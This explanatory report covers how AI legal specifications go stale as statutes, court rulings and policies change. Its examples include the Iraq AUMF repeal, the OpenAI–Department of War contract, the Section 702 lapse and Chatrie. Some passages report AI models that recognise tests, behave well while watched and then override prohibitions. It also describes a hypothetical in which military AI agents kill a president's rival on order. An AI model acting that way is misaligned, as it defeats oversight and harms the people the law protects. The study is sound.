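# Keeping AI Legal Specifications Current as Statutes, Case Law and Treaty Obligations Change

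## What an AI legal specification is and why it goes out of date

An AI legal specification is the set of written legal rules that an AI system is meant to follow, together with the training data, instructions and filters used to implement them. These specifications matter most where the law limits when a state may use force and whom it may put under surveillance. The rules come from statutes, court rulings, treaties and government policy, all of which change. If the specification is not updated to match, the system keeps applying rules that are no longer in force or fails to apply new ones.

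The repeal of the Iraq war authorizations shows how an AI legal specification can go out of date. In 2002 Congress passed an authorization for the use of military force (AUMF), a statute that lets the president use force without a formal declaration of war, against Saddam Hussein's government. It remained in force for more than twenty years after that government fell. President Trump cited it as his legal authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). On 18 December 2025 he signed the annual defense policy act, which repealed the 2002 authorization and the 1991 one for the Gulf War. If an AI assistant for military lawyers had been given the instruction "The 2002 authorization is in force and can support operations in Iraq," the repeal would have made that instruction false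 without any change to the system.

The change was also easy to miss. The repeal was on pages 2902 and 2903 of the act, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars*. The White House's signing notice, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025), covers spending, military pay and other authorities but does not mention the repeal. The 2001 authorization, on which US counterterrorism operations rest, has nearly the same name and stayed in force, so an engineer who corrected the specification by deleting every reference to "the AUMF" would have introduced a new error.

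### Where the rules sit

One legal rule usually appears in several parts of an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on using law to guide AI systems and covers most of these parts.

The most visible kind of AI legal specification is the published behaviour document, which developers call a "model spec" or a "constitution". OpenAI's requires its models to comply with applicable laws. A requirement this general is slow to go out of date because it names no particular law, but it doesn't specify how the model should find out what the law currently is.

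Much of the information a model relies on comes from training. Developers first train it on very large collections of text, including case law, legislation and legal treatises, then refine it with examples and ratings that reward outputs in line with the behaviour document. Nobody can edit a trained model the way they would edit a paragraph, but an operator can rewrite the system prompt, which is ordinary text placed ahead of the user's request, in minutes. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting rules in the system prompt for working out which country's law applies, and maintaining an up-to-date library of legal texts for each jurisdiction that the system can search while it works.

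Filters are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, sorts content into hazard categories based partly on legal concepts, such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. Finally, the contract between developer and customer can cite specific legal authorities. The terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) name the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance statutes, an executive order and a dated departmental directive.

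In the Iraq case, an operator could have corrected the system prompt the same afternoon. But the model would still have been trained on two decades of text that treats the 2002 authorization as law in force, and any filter or contract clause based on the old position would have remained unchanged.

### Law-following AI

Writing legal limits into a system is of little use if the system ignores them whenever its user asks. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer, beyond answering questions) to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for and obeys the law only when breaking it would have too serious consequences for that person. They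 would give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let an agent run some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, especially in armies and intelligence agencies. Officials face less risk from lawsuits and prosecution than private wrongdoers do, because they may have immunity, the state may promise to pay their damages, and they may be pardoned. The remaining deterrent is the official's own fear of prison or disgrace, which an AI agent lacks by default. The more than forty scholars at the workshop disagreed about much, including how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than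 it deters the government's human staff. Some rules that bind the executive branch are also unlikely ever to reach a court, so violating them may bring no lawsuit.

The other reason is that a leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical case set in 2032 in which a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers given that order would have had a duty to disobey it.

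Current AI models can read statutes as written and use search tools, so a capable agent could find the applicable law and follow changes in it. O'Keefe and colleagues make this argument against earlier legal scholars, who mostly imagined engineers translating a small, fixed set of laws into computer code before deployment and rewriting the code whenever the law changed. If agents could track the law perfectly, most of the updating problem would go away. Kolt and colleagues agree in part, because what a law-following system must comply with changes automatically whenever a legislature or court acts, but they add that developers will still have to update both the legal materials the system draws on and the tests that check its compliance. This matters more for military systems. A system on a classified network may have no access to the open web, and many of the orders that bind it are secret,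 so someone has to load them by hand.

### Who can change the law, and how fast

The law on force and surveillance comes in layers. The table uses the United States as an example; other countries have similar layers with different procedures.

| Layer | Who can change it | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose, three-quarters of the states ratify | Years to decades; the last amendment dates from 1992 |
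| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Usually months to years |
| Court ruling | The same court later, a higher court, or Congress where the ruling interprets a statute | Years of litigation, then a single day |
| Treaty | The member states together, by amendment; one state for itself, by withdrawing | Years to amend; often months from notice of withdrawal |
| Customary international law (practice that states follow because they regard it as binding) | States generally, through what they do and accept | Usually decades |
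| Executive order (the president's written instruction to the executive branch) | The president | A day |
| Departmental directive | The head of the department or a deputy | Days if the department wishes; often years |
| Rules of engagement (orders on when forces may use force, and against whom) | Defense leaders and authorized commanders | Days or hours |

In domestic law, a lower layer may add limits to a higher one but cannot permit what the higher one forbids. International layers fit this hierarchy less neatly, because a state can change its own statute and still be bound by its treaty obligations to other states. A change in a higher layer can also remove the legal basis for a lower-layer document whose text has not changed. For example, an order that relied on the 2002 authorization lost that basis on the day the authorization was repealed.

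The right-hand column doesn't show that a slow layer can still change abruptly. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 authorization in 2019, but negotiators stripped the provision from the final bill. The House voted for repeal again in June 2021, and the Senate followed in March 2023. JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains that these two votes produced no law because they fell in different sessions. The repeal succeeded only when both chambers put it into the 2025 defense bill. Anyone maintaining a specification had six years of warning, including several failed attempts, before a single signature changed the law.

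The pace at which a single directive changes can vary widely. Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A maintainer who had scheduled checks based on the directive's earlier pace would have checked far too rarely.

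The layer also determines who can take a protection away. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, discussing OpenAI's contract, points out that the department can rewrite its own policies but cannot change a statute. The requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force is currently in Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft bill that would put the same words into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that bill passed, the wording in a specification might stay the same, but the department could no longer remove the requirement on its own.

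Customary international law has no single official text, so in practice a specification will contain some government's reading of it, and that reading can change suddenly. Until July 2023, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, its guide for military lawyers and commanders, stated that customary law contains no presumption that a person is a civilian. The update that month reversed this, as Lawfare describes, and Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls the earlier view a longstanding position of the department. State practice had presumably not changed so suddenly. An AI system that had learned from the older manual would now give a targeting officer the wrong starting point for deciding whom to treat as a civilian.

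### Dates in the model and dates in the law

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 has learned a great deal about the 2002 Iraq authorization but nothing about the December 2025 act that repealed it. Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model with the question. Retrieval software could give this model the text of the repeal, but only if the legal database it searches holds the act and the search finds the right two pages.

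A change in the law binds from its effective date, which is often later than the day of adoption. If a legislature passes a surveillance statute in March that takes effect on 1 July, the old rule governs through June. The first page of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, is unusually helpful because it gives the effective date, 25 January 2023, and identifies the 2012 version it cancels.

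The applicable version of a law is the one that governs a given act, usually the version in force when the act took place. A lawyer reviewing the Soleimani strike today has to read the 2002 authorization as it stood in 2020, even though Congress has since repealed it. An AI system that always uses the newest text will therefore apply the wrong law to past acts, and also to present acts whenever that text has not yet taken effect.

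### Three kinds of failure

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI system to search a store of intercepted messages for a citizen's name. A statute forbids the search without a warrant, the analyst has none, and the system runs the search anyway. This failure could have any of three causes, which look the same to the analyst but each need a different repair.

An AI legal specification may be out of date because, for example, the legislature added a warrant requirement last month and nobody has put it into the system. Someone has to notice the change, write it down correctly and update every place where the old rule appears.

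A model may also fail to follow a specification that is current. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues, against O'Keefe and colleagues, that even a highly accurate statement of the law does not ensure obedience, because a capable model may recognize a test, behave well during it and act differently afterwards. She relies on laboratory experiments in which AI agents overrode explicit prohibitions. Those experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen with a warrant rule in a working intelligence system. There is not much other evidence because, as Kolt and colleagues note, existing tests mostly measure how well models perform legal tasks and rarely whether they comply with the law while doing something else. Rewriting the rule will not fix this failure, which requires better training, testing and monitoring.

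In the remaining case, the specification included the warrant requirement until last week, when someone with access to the system prompt removed it, although the legislature had not changed the law. The model then followed its instructions, and a test written from the altered specification would have passed it. An investigator needs the law in force on the day of the search and a record of who changed the specification, when, and on what authority to find this failure. Restricting who can make changes and requiring approval for them addresses the problem, but makes it harder to update out-of-date rules quickly. A faster update process keeps the system closer to the law, but also lets anyone who gains control of that process change the system's behavior more quickly.

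## Choosing between law fixed at a date and law as amended

The owner of a legal specification must first decide whether it should follow the law as it stood on a fixed date or the law as amended. If the specification ties an AI system to the surveillance law of 1 January 2026, a statute that Congress passes in March does not change it, and the maintainer's job is to keep the January rules intact. If it ties the system to surveillance law as amended, the specification is wrong from the date the March statute takes effect until someone corrects it.

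A rule can refer to a law as it stood on a stated date, which is a fixed reference, or to the law as amended from time to time, which is a moving reference. Drafters often don't make clear which they mean, and a contract that OpenAI signed in 2026 has led to a long argument over this question.

### Static and dynamic incorporation

Legislatures faced this choice long before AI developers did, because a statute can borrow rules from another body of law by citing them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Static incorporation adopts the cited text as it stood on one date. Dynamic incorporation also adopts later amendments, so the borrowing law changes without a further vote by the legislature that passed it. Michael Dorf's *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008) gives the example of a state tax code that uses the current federal definition of income. Dynamic incorporation saves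 legislatures work and can give them better rules, but it also gives lawmaking power to whoever amends the cited law. Dorf argues that the loss to self-government grows as the arrangement becomes harder to revoke.

The Assimilative Crimes Act has at different times borrowed state law as fixed at a date and state law as amended. In federal enclaves such as military bases, it applies the surrounding state's criminal law when Congress has not defined an offence itself. Justice Burton traced the act's development in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). The original act of 1825 did not mention later changes in state law. Chief Justice Marshall held that it reached only state laws in force when Congress passed it, so a burglary offence that New York created in 1829 did not apply at West Point. To adopt newer state laws, Congress had to pass the act again, which it did in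 1866, 1874, 1898 and 1909.

In 1933 Congress tried a hybrid, under which a state offence applied on a base only if it had been in force on a recent stated date and was still in force when the defendant acted. State repeals therefore took effect on the base at once, but new state offences did not apply there until Congress updated the date. In 1948 Congress dropped the date, so the reference followed state law as amended.

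*United States v. Sharpnack* tested that last version. Prosecutors charged Sharpnack with committing offences at a Texas air force base in 1955, under Texas laws enacted in 1950. The trial judge dismissed the charges, ruling that Congress could not adopt laws that had not yet been written. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Burton reasoned that Congress could have renewed the borrowing every year or even every day, so it could do the same with one standing provision. He called this a "continuing adoption" of state law and denied that it was a delegation, noting that Congress could still exclude any particular state law. Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected to it as a delegation because a moving reference can bring in a law that would never win a majority in Congress, such as one requiring racial segregation on buses.

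The objection is stronger when the borrowing legislature has no control over the lawmaker. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, attacks the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to import plants or animals in violation of a foreign country's laws, including those adopted later. The Justice Department investigated Gibson Guitar under a ministerial order from Madagascar. In another case, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction even though the foreign country's attorney general and one of its courts had by then concluded that the local law was invalid. A moving reference can therefore still miss a change if the people applying it don't accept that the change counts.

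No constitutional rule stops a private company from letting others write its legal specification, but the concern behind the doctrine still applies, because a moving reference lets someone else change the company's rule without asking. Burton could point to Congress's power to exclude a state law it disliked, whereas a developer that has put a moving reference into a contract needs the customer's agreement to exclude a law.

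### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War run its models on classified networks, and it published some of the clauses the next day. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither clause fixes the law or policy at a date, so if the department removes a human-control requirement from its policy, the ban covers fewer cases.

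The published clauses cite only one document by date, weapons directive 3000.09 ("dtd 25 January 2023"), in a sentence requiring tests before deployment. For intelligence work, the contract names the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 and Executive Order 12333. It gives no date for the executive order, and the years in the other two citations are part of the statutes' names. If those years fixed a version, the contract would apply FISA as Congress passed it in 1978, which neither side proposes.

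OpenAI nevertheless told the public that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so that use of its models must stay within today's standards even if the government changes them. When a user on X asked which provision did this, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships for government, quoted the published clause. The user then asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the department acts, and she said OpenAI had intended the law at signing.

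Critics replied that, under contract law, the words would not normally refer to the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten, whose contributors had consulted an expert in national security law, called that reading highly non-standard and added that the later clauses do not automatically override the undated permission at the start. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) give the fullest reply in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, arguing that "applicable law" means the law at the time of performance.

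They base this partly on Supreme Court cases about the government's power to change the law. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), as they describe it, a railroad had given the Mottleys free passes for life to settle a claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court refused to enforce the old promise. OpenAI claims that its contract would continue to forbid something that a later statute might allow. *Mottley* is less relevant to that claim than it first appears, because it stops a contract from preserving something that a later statute forbids. A supplier that restricts how a customer uses its product doesn't limit what Congress can pass, and private contracts routinely restrict lawful conduct.

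Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the wording is better. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed with federal regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld say the Court read this as a duty to obey new laws as Congress passed them. Parties can exclude later changes with a freezing clause, which names the signing date. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the published text has none. Howard and Versweyveld think the dated sentence about Directive 3000.09 only describes the directive. Even if a court gave that sentence full force, it would fix only the testing requirement, because the limit on autonomous weapons depends on "Department policy", which is undated.

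OpenAI's claim could still be right if an unpublished clause fixes the date, or if the department shared OpenAI's reading when it signed. The published clauses show neither. Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, takes the more cautious position in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the public cannot assess how the claimed freeze works without the full agreement. OpenAI also notes that it could end the contract if the department violated the terms. But if "applicable law" includes later changes, the department could loosen its own policy and act on the looser version without violating the terms.

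On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment under which, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment adds that the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

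The sentence about purchased data is the closest the published text comes to a fixed standard. US agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). A promise to follow the law would therefore allow the practice, whether it meant the law at signing or the law next year. An explicit ban rules out the practice even where the law permits it.

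Tillipman notes that the phrase before the ban, "consistent with applicable laws", could either reinforce it or make it conditional on those laws. She thinks the rest of the contract favours the conditional reading, which would leave the Pentagon to interpret the limit. She also objects to the word "intentionally". The published text doesn't define domestic surveillance, so the parties could dispute whether the ban covers information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

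### "Any lawful use" in other contracts

OpenAI's wording follows a general policy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Tillipman. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar requirement.

A clause of this kind is a moving reference to the whole of the law. Because it names no statute or date, it covers every later change at every level of law, including directives the department writes for itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, drew that conclusion about the published OpenAI text.

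More of the paperwork became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the department's deals with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Google and xAI had also reached agreements for classified networks, but the government had not yet released the equivalent documents. Anthropic had refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract document of 27 February.

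The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal allows any use the government deems legal. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, replied that the signed agreement contains the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders can't settle this because parts of the agreement are redacted. The redacted text could contain a clause fixing the law at a date, but neither report mentions one.

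The release also included a version of the contract containing a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft from the department and that OpenAI rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract but later retracted this. Whoever is right, choosing between law fixed at a date and law as amended achieves little alone, because a model that almost never refuses will do what the law forbids in either case, unless a filter or a person stops it.

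### Who gets to move the rules

Kolt and colleagues argue that legislatures and courts, at least in democracies, work through public procedures that companies writing behaviour documents lack. This is a case for moving references, which let changes made through those procedures update the system's target "automatically". A fixed reference keeps the system tied to whatever a developer or an earlier government found acceptable on the chosen date, so voters who want the system to follow a different rule can't bring that about by electing a new legislature.

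The argument against using law as amended is that whoever changes the law also changes the system. The danger is greatest where the executive branch can change the rules alone, as with departmental directives. In the OpenAI contract, the department is also the customer, so a moving reference to "Department policy" lets the customer rewrite a limit on itself. The Assimilative Crimes Act was less lopsided, because the states that wrote the borrowed law were not the people it restrained on the bases. Tillipman adds that the government is often the only one interpreting a limit when the system is used, so it can move the limit without amending any text.

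Kolt and colleagues concede a different weakness, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Law tends to react to a technology after the fact, so a reference to law as amended permits whatever the legislature has not yet forbidden. A reference fixed to today's law does the same, which is why OpenAI needed extra wording to deal with purchased data.

### Four designs

A drafter can also combine the two kinds of reference. One combination holds the system to whichever is stricter, the law at the fixed date or the law as amended. Another fixes a short core of limits and lets everything else follow the law as amended. The table shows how these combinations and the two pure designs handle three invented changes, assuming a fixed date of 1 January 2026 and that someone loads each change on time.

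In the first case, Congress forbids agencies to buy Americans' location records without a warrant. In the second, Congress repeals a rule requiring analysts to get a warrant before searching intercepted messages for a citizen's name. In the third, the Supreme Court strikes down a statute that let an agency collect telephone records without a warrant.

| Design | New privacy protection | Repealed protection | Court strikes down a power |
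|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keeps helping with purchases that are now illegal | Still refuses the search without a warrant | Keeps helping with the collection, unless the ruling counts as part of January's law |
| Moving | Refuses from the effective date | Runs the search from the effective date | Stops, if the reference covers court rulings |
| Stricter of the two | Refuses from the effective date | Still refuses | Stops, if the reference covers court rulings |
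| Fixed core, moving detail | Refuses from the effective date | Still refuses if the warrant rule is in the core; otherwise runs the search | Stops, if the moving part covers court rulings |

A purely fixed reference fails badly in the first case. The new statute binds the agency's officials regardless of the specification, so the system would be helping them break the law. A fixed reference is safe only as an extra limit on a system that must also obey current law, which is how both combined designs use it.

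The court ruling leaves the text of the statute unchanged, so a specification that refers to "the statute as amended" will miss it. The drafter has to refer to the law in force, including court decisions. With a fixed reference, a lawyer could argue that the law of 1 January never included the power, because American courts generally treat a constitutional ruling as a statement of what the law already was. The drafter should therefore say whether the fixed date means the law as officials understood it that day or as courts later explain it.

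Under the stricter-of-the-two design, the system may do something only if the law allowed it on the fixed date and still allows it now, so it refuses if either version forbids the act. Congress applied the same double test to crimes in 1933. There it made the law more lenient, because a defendant could be punished only if both versions of state law punished his conduct.

The double test protects strongly against changes that loosen the law, but it works poorly for the law on the use of force, where much of a government's authority comes from new grants. If Congress authorized military action against a new enemy in 2027, the system would refuse to support it because no such authority existed on 1 January 2026. Defence ministries are unlikely to accept that. The test is much better suited to rules that protect people from the state than to rules that give the state authority to act.

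It also assumes that one can always tell which rule is stricter. Suppose the old law made an agency keep its search records for five years so that auditors could check them, and a new law makes it delete them after one year to protect privacy. Neither is stricter in general, and the system can't comply with both. Over the years, the system would also accumulate limits that legislatures had repealed for good reasons. Someone could move the fixed date forward, as Congress did each time it reenacted the Assimilative Crimes Act, but that drops every protection repealed in between, so a change of date that looks routine can greatly loosen the limits on the system.

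Fixing only a core of the law at a date, and letting the detail change with amendments, avoids most of these problems. New grants of authority take effect unless they affect the core, and the maintainer tracks only one version of most rules. The drafter should write the core only as prohibitions, because a permission in the core could override a new protection, just as a fixed reference can.

The core also needs its own definitions, or changes in the moving part can weaken it. Astral Codex Ten notes that Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never defines "appropriate", which the US government has called "a flexible term". If a developer copied the phrase into a core that nobody may change, the department could still reduce what the phrase requires by deciding that less human judgment is appropriate. A rule such as "a named officer must approve each target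 before the system passes it to a weapon" would be much harder to loosen that way. It would also be harder to agree on, and it would forbid some defensive systems that have to fire faster than an officer can approve.

Whoever writes the core takes the subjects it covers away from later legislatures, at least as far as the system is concerned. That is easier to defend for a ban on helping to kill a president's political rivals than for a particular retention period or warrant procedure, on which reasonable legislatures differ and change their minds. For ordinary surveillance rules that Congress has written into statute, it is usually better to refer to the law as amended, because loosening those rules takes a public vote. The case for fixing a limit is strongest when the limit exists only in a policy that the system's own user can rewrite.

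## Detecting changes in statutes, court rulings and government policy

A specification that refers to the law as amended stays correct only if its maintainer learns of each amendment. A specification with a fixed core needs the same attention, because the system must also obey current law. The maintainer therefore needs a watch list with one entry for each rule. Each entry names the sources of law behind the rule, the body that can change each source, where that body publishes changes, and any date on which a source expires or comes up for review. It should also record who last checked the sources and when, so that readers can tell whether a rule is unchanged because the law stayed the same or because nobody checked.

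The table gives sample entries for four US rules.

| Rule | Sources behind it | Who can change them | Where changes appear | Next known date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on searching intercepted messages for an American's name | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA); a yearly court certification | Congress; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | New public laws; court orders, often secret for months | Certification expires in March 2027 |
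| A warrant before police demand phone location records from a company | The Fourth Amendment, as the Supreme Court read it in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | The Supreme Court; lower courts on points it left open | Published opinions and court dockets | None fixed; *Chatrie* is back in a lower court |
| Human judgment over force used by autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Department of Defense; the president can order a change | The department's website; presidential memoranda | Update due by 3 September 2026, then yearly reviews |
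| Presuming that a person is a civilian | Customary law, as the Law of War Manual states it | The department, for its manual | The department's website | None |

Treaties belong on the list too, although leaving a treaty works differently from repealing a statute. No single alert service would cover all of these entries. For instance, Congress did not have to publish anything on the day Section 702 expired.

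### Section 702 and its expiry dates

Section 702 lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, and officials can later search the collection by an American's name. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and has set a new date at every renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) counts four renewals. Congress passed one of them in December 2023 as part of the annual defense policy act, the same kind of bill that later repealed the Iraq authorizations, so a maintainer who followed only surveillance bills would have missed it.

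Renewals are also how Congress usually amends the section. The April 2024 act loosened some rules and tightened others. It let agencies use Section 702 to collect intelligence on the international drug trade, and it extended the duty to assist to more companies with access to communications equipment. It also barred the FBI, with some exceptions, from searching the collected messages solely for evidence of a crime.

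The 2024 act also banned outright "abouts" collection, which means gathering messages that mention a target but are not to or from the target. Before 2024, the government could resume this practice with the surveillance court's approval, after giving congressional committees 30 days to review its plan. A maintainer who recorded the act only as "renewed until April 2026" would have missed all of these changes.

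The 2024 act set the next repeal for 20 April 2026. Two days earlier, Congress moved it to 30 April in *Public Law 119-84* (2026). On 30 April, *Public Law 119-87* (2026) moved it again, to 12 June. The text of this extension, *S. 4465* (2026), is a few lines long and replaces one date with another in section 403(b) of the 2008 act that created Section 702. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, prints that provision as a note rather than as part of Section 702. Software that compared old and new versions of Section 702 itself would therefore have found no difference.

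The same bill made the new date effective on the day of enactment or on 29 April, whichever came first. The law took effect a day before the date on its official record, so software that assumes a law never takes effect before enactment would have stored the wrong date.

Copies of the Code also lag behind Congress. A consolidated text merges a statute with its amendments, but only up to the last law its editors have included. One online copy of 50 U.S.C. § 4826, an unrelated section, is marked at the top of the page as current through Public Law 119-73 and last updated on 29 March 2026. A maintainer using a copy that old in May would have had neither extension, but could have found the gap by comparing the public law number on the page with the latest one.

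Congress did not agree on a third extension. H.R. 9238, a House bill in the Congressional Record, would have moved the repeal date to 2 July. On 11 June the House voted down an extension by 198 to 218, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). The repeal took effect on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the repeal removed all of Title VII of FISA, which also covered the targeting of Americans abroad. Nobody had to sign anything for the repeal to take effect, so detecting it would have required a calendar entry for that date.

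### The certifications that outlast the statute

The repeal did not end the surveillance, because the agencies work under yearly certifications. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they have collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified, checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment and can approve them for up to a year. The government then issues directives ordering communications companies to help. The search rules can therefore change at each certification without any action by Congress.

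A transition clause in the 2008 act keeps existing orders and directives in effect until their own expiry dates. The court last approved certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that opposes renewing the section without more protection for Americans. Collection can lawfully continue under them until March 2027.

Some commentators thought companies might now refuse to cooperate, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the transition clause preserves the directives and the companies' protection from lawsuits, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying. In 2008, after a temporary predecessor of Section 702 had expired, the court concluded that directives issued before the expiry remained in effect. In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially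 reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter relying on The Intercept's reporting. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that companies would not refuse to comply.

An entry that read "Section 702 is in force" would now be wrong. But "Section 702 is repealed" would be dangerous too. It could make an AI system refuse lawful work, or lead a maintainer to delete the statute's limits on searches while the searches continue. Title VII still governs whatever the agencies do under the surviving orders, including those searches. The entry needs two stages:

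- **Until the certification expires:** the rules of Title VII apply to collection and searches under it.
- **After it expires:** the government generally needs a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

It should also ask a lawyer which rules will apply after March 2027 to searches of messages the agencies already hold.

Congress could make this entry out of date at any time. It had not renewed the section by the second half of November 2026, but *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a push to renew it through the annual defense bill. The executive branch might also act alone. In June, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The maintainer therefore has to watch the defense bill and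 new executive orders as well as FISA.

Some changes never appear on a public website, or appear there too late. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an undisclosed March court order that criticized agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The government had apparently still not published the order by 22 June. An engineer building such a filter would need to know about it. For a classified system, someone with a security clearance has to maintain part of the watch list.

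### How Carpenter and Chatrie changed the law without changing its text

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, has had the same wording since 1791, but the Supreme Court has changed what counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply that doctrine to records of the cell towers a phone had used, because such records reveal nearly all of a person's movements. The case involved at least seven days of records from a phone carrier. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains that the ruling left open whether records covering shorter periods or held by other companies had the same protection.

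Those questions reached the Court in a case about a robbery in Virginia. In 2019 police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was near a place at a given time. The warrant required Google to produce data on phones within 150 metres of a credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list in stages to three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

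Chatrie lost in every court below the Supreme Court, but the answer to whether police had searched his data kept changing. In 2022 the trial judge ruled that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably relied on a warrant. In 2024 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, ruled that there had been no search. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* recounts that the full court then reheard the case, which set the panel's ruling aside, and split 7–7 on whether there had been a search. The full court affirmed the trial court in one sentence. An evenly divided court sets no precedent, so the question was open again. An alert that reported only "affirmed" would have missed both changes.

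Federal appeals courts also bind only their own regions. A month after the Fourth Circuit panel found no search, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are unconstitutional altogether. For a time, an AI system that applied one national rule would have been wrong in one of the two regions. A ruling's entry therefore has to record where the ruling applies.

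In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained location records from Google. Justice Kagan compared these records with the tower records in *Carpenter*. Google could place a phone within about 20 metres, while the tower records only narrowed its location to an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google also logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times in the tower records. The Court made no exception for short periods, and it rejected the government's argument that users had given up their privacy by turning on Google's location service.

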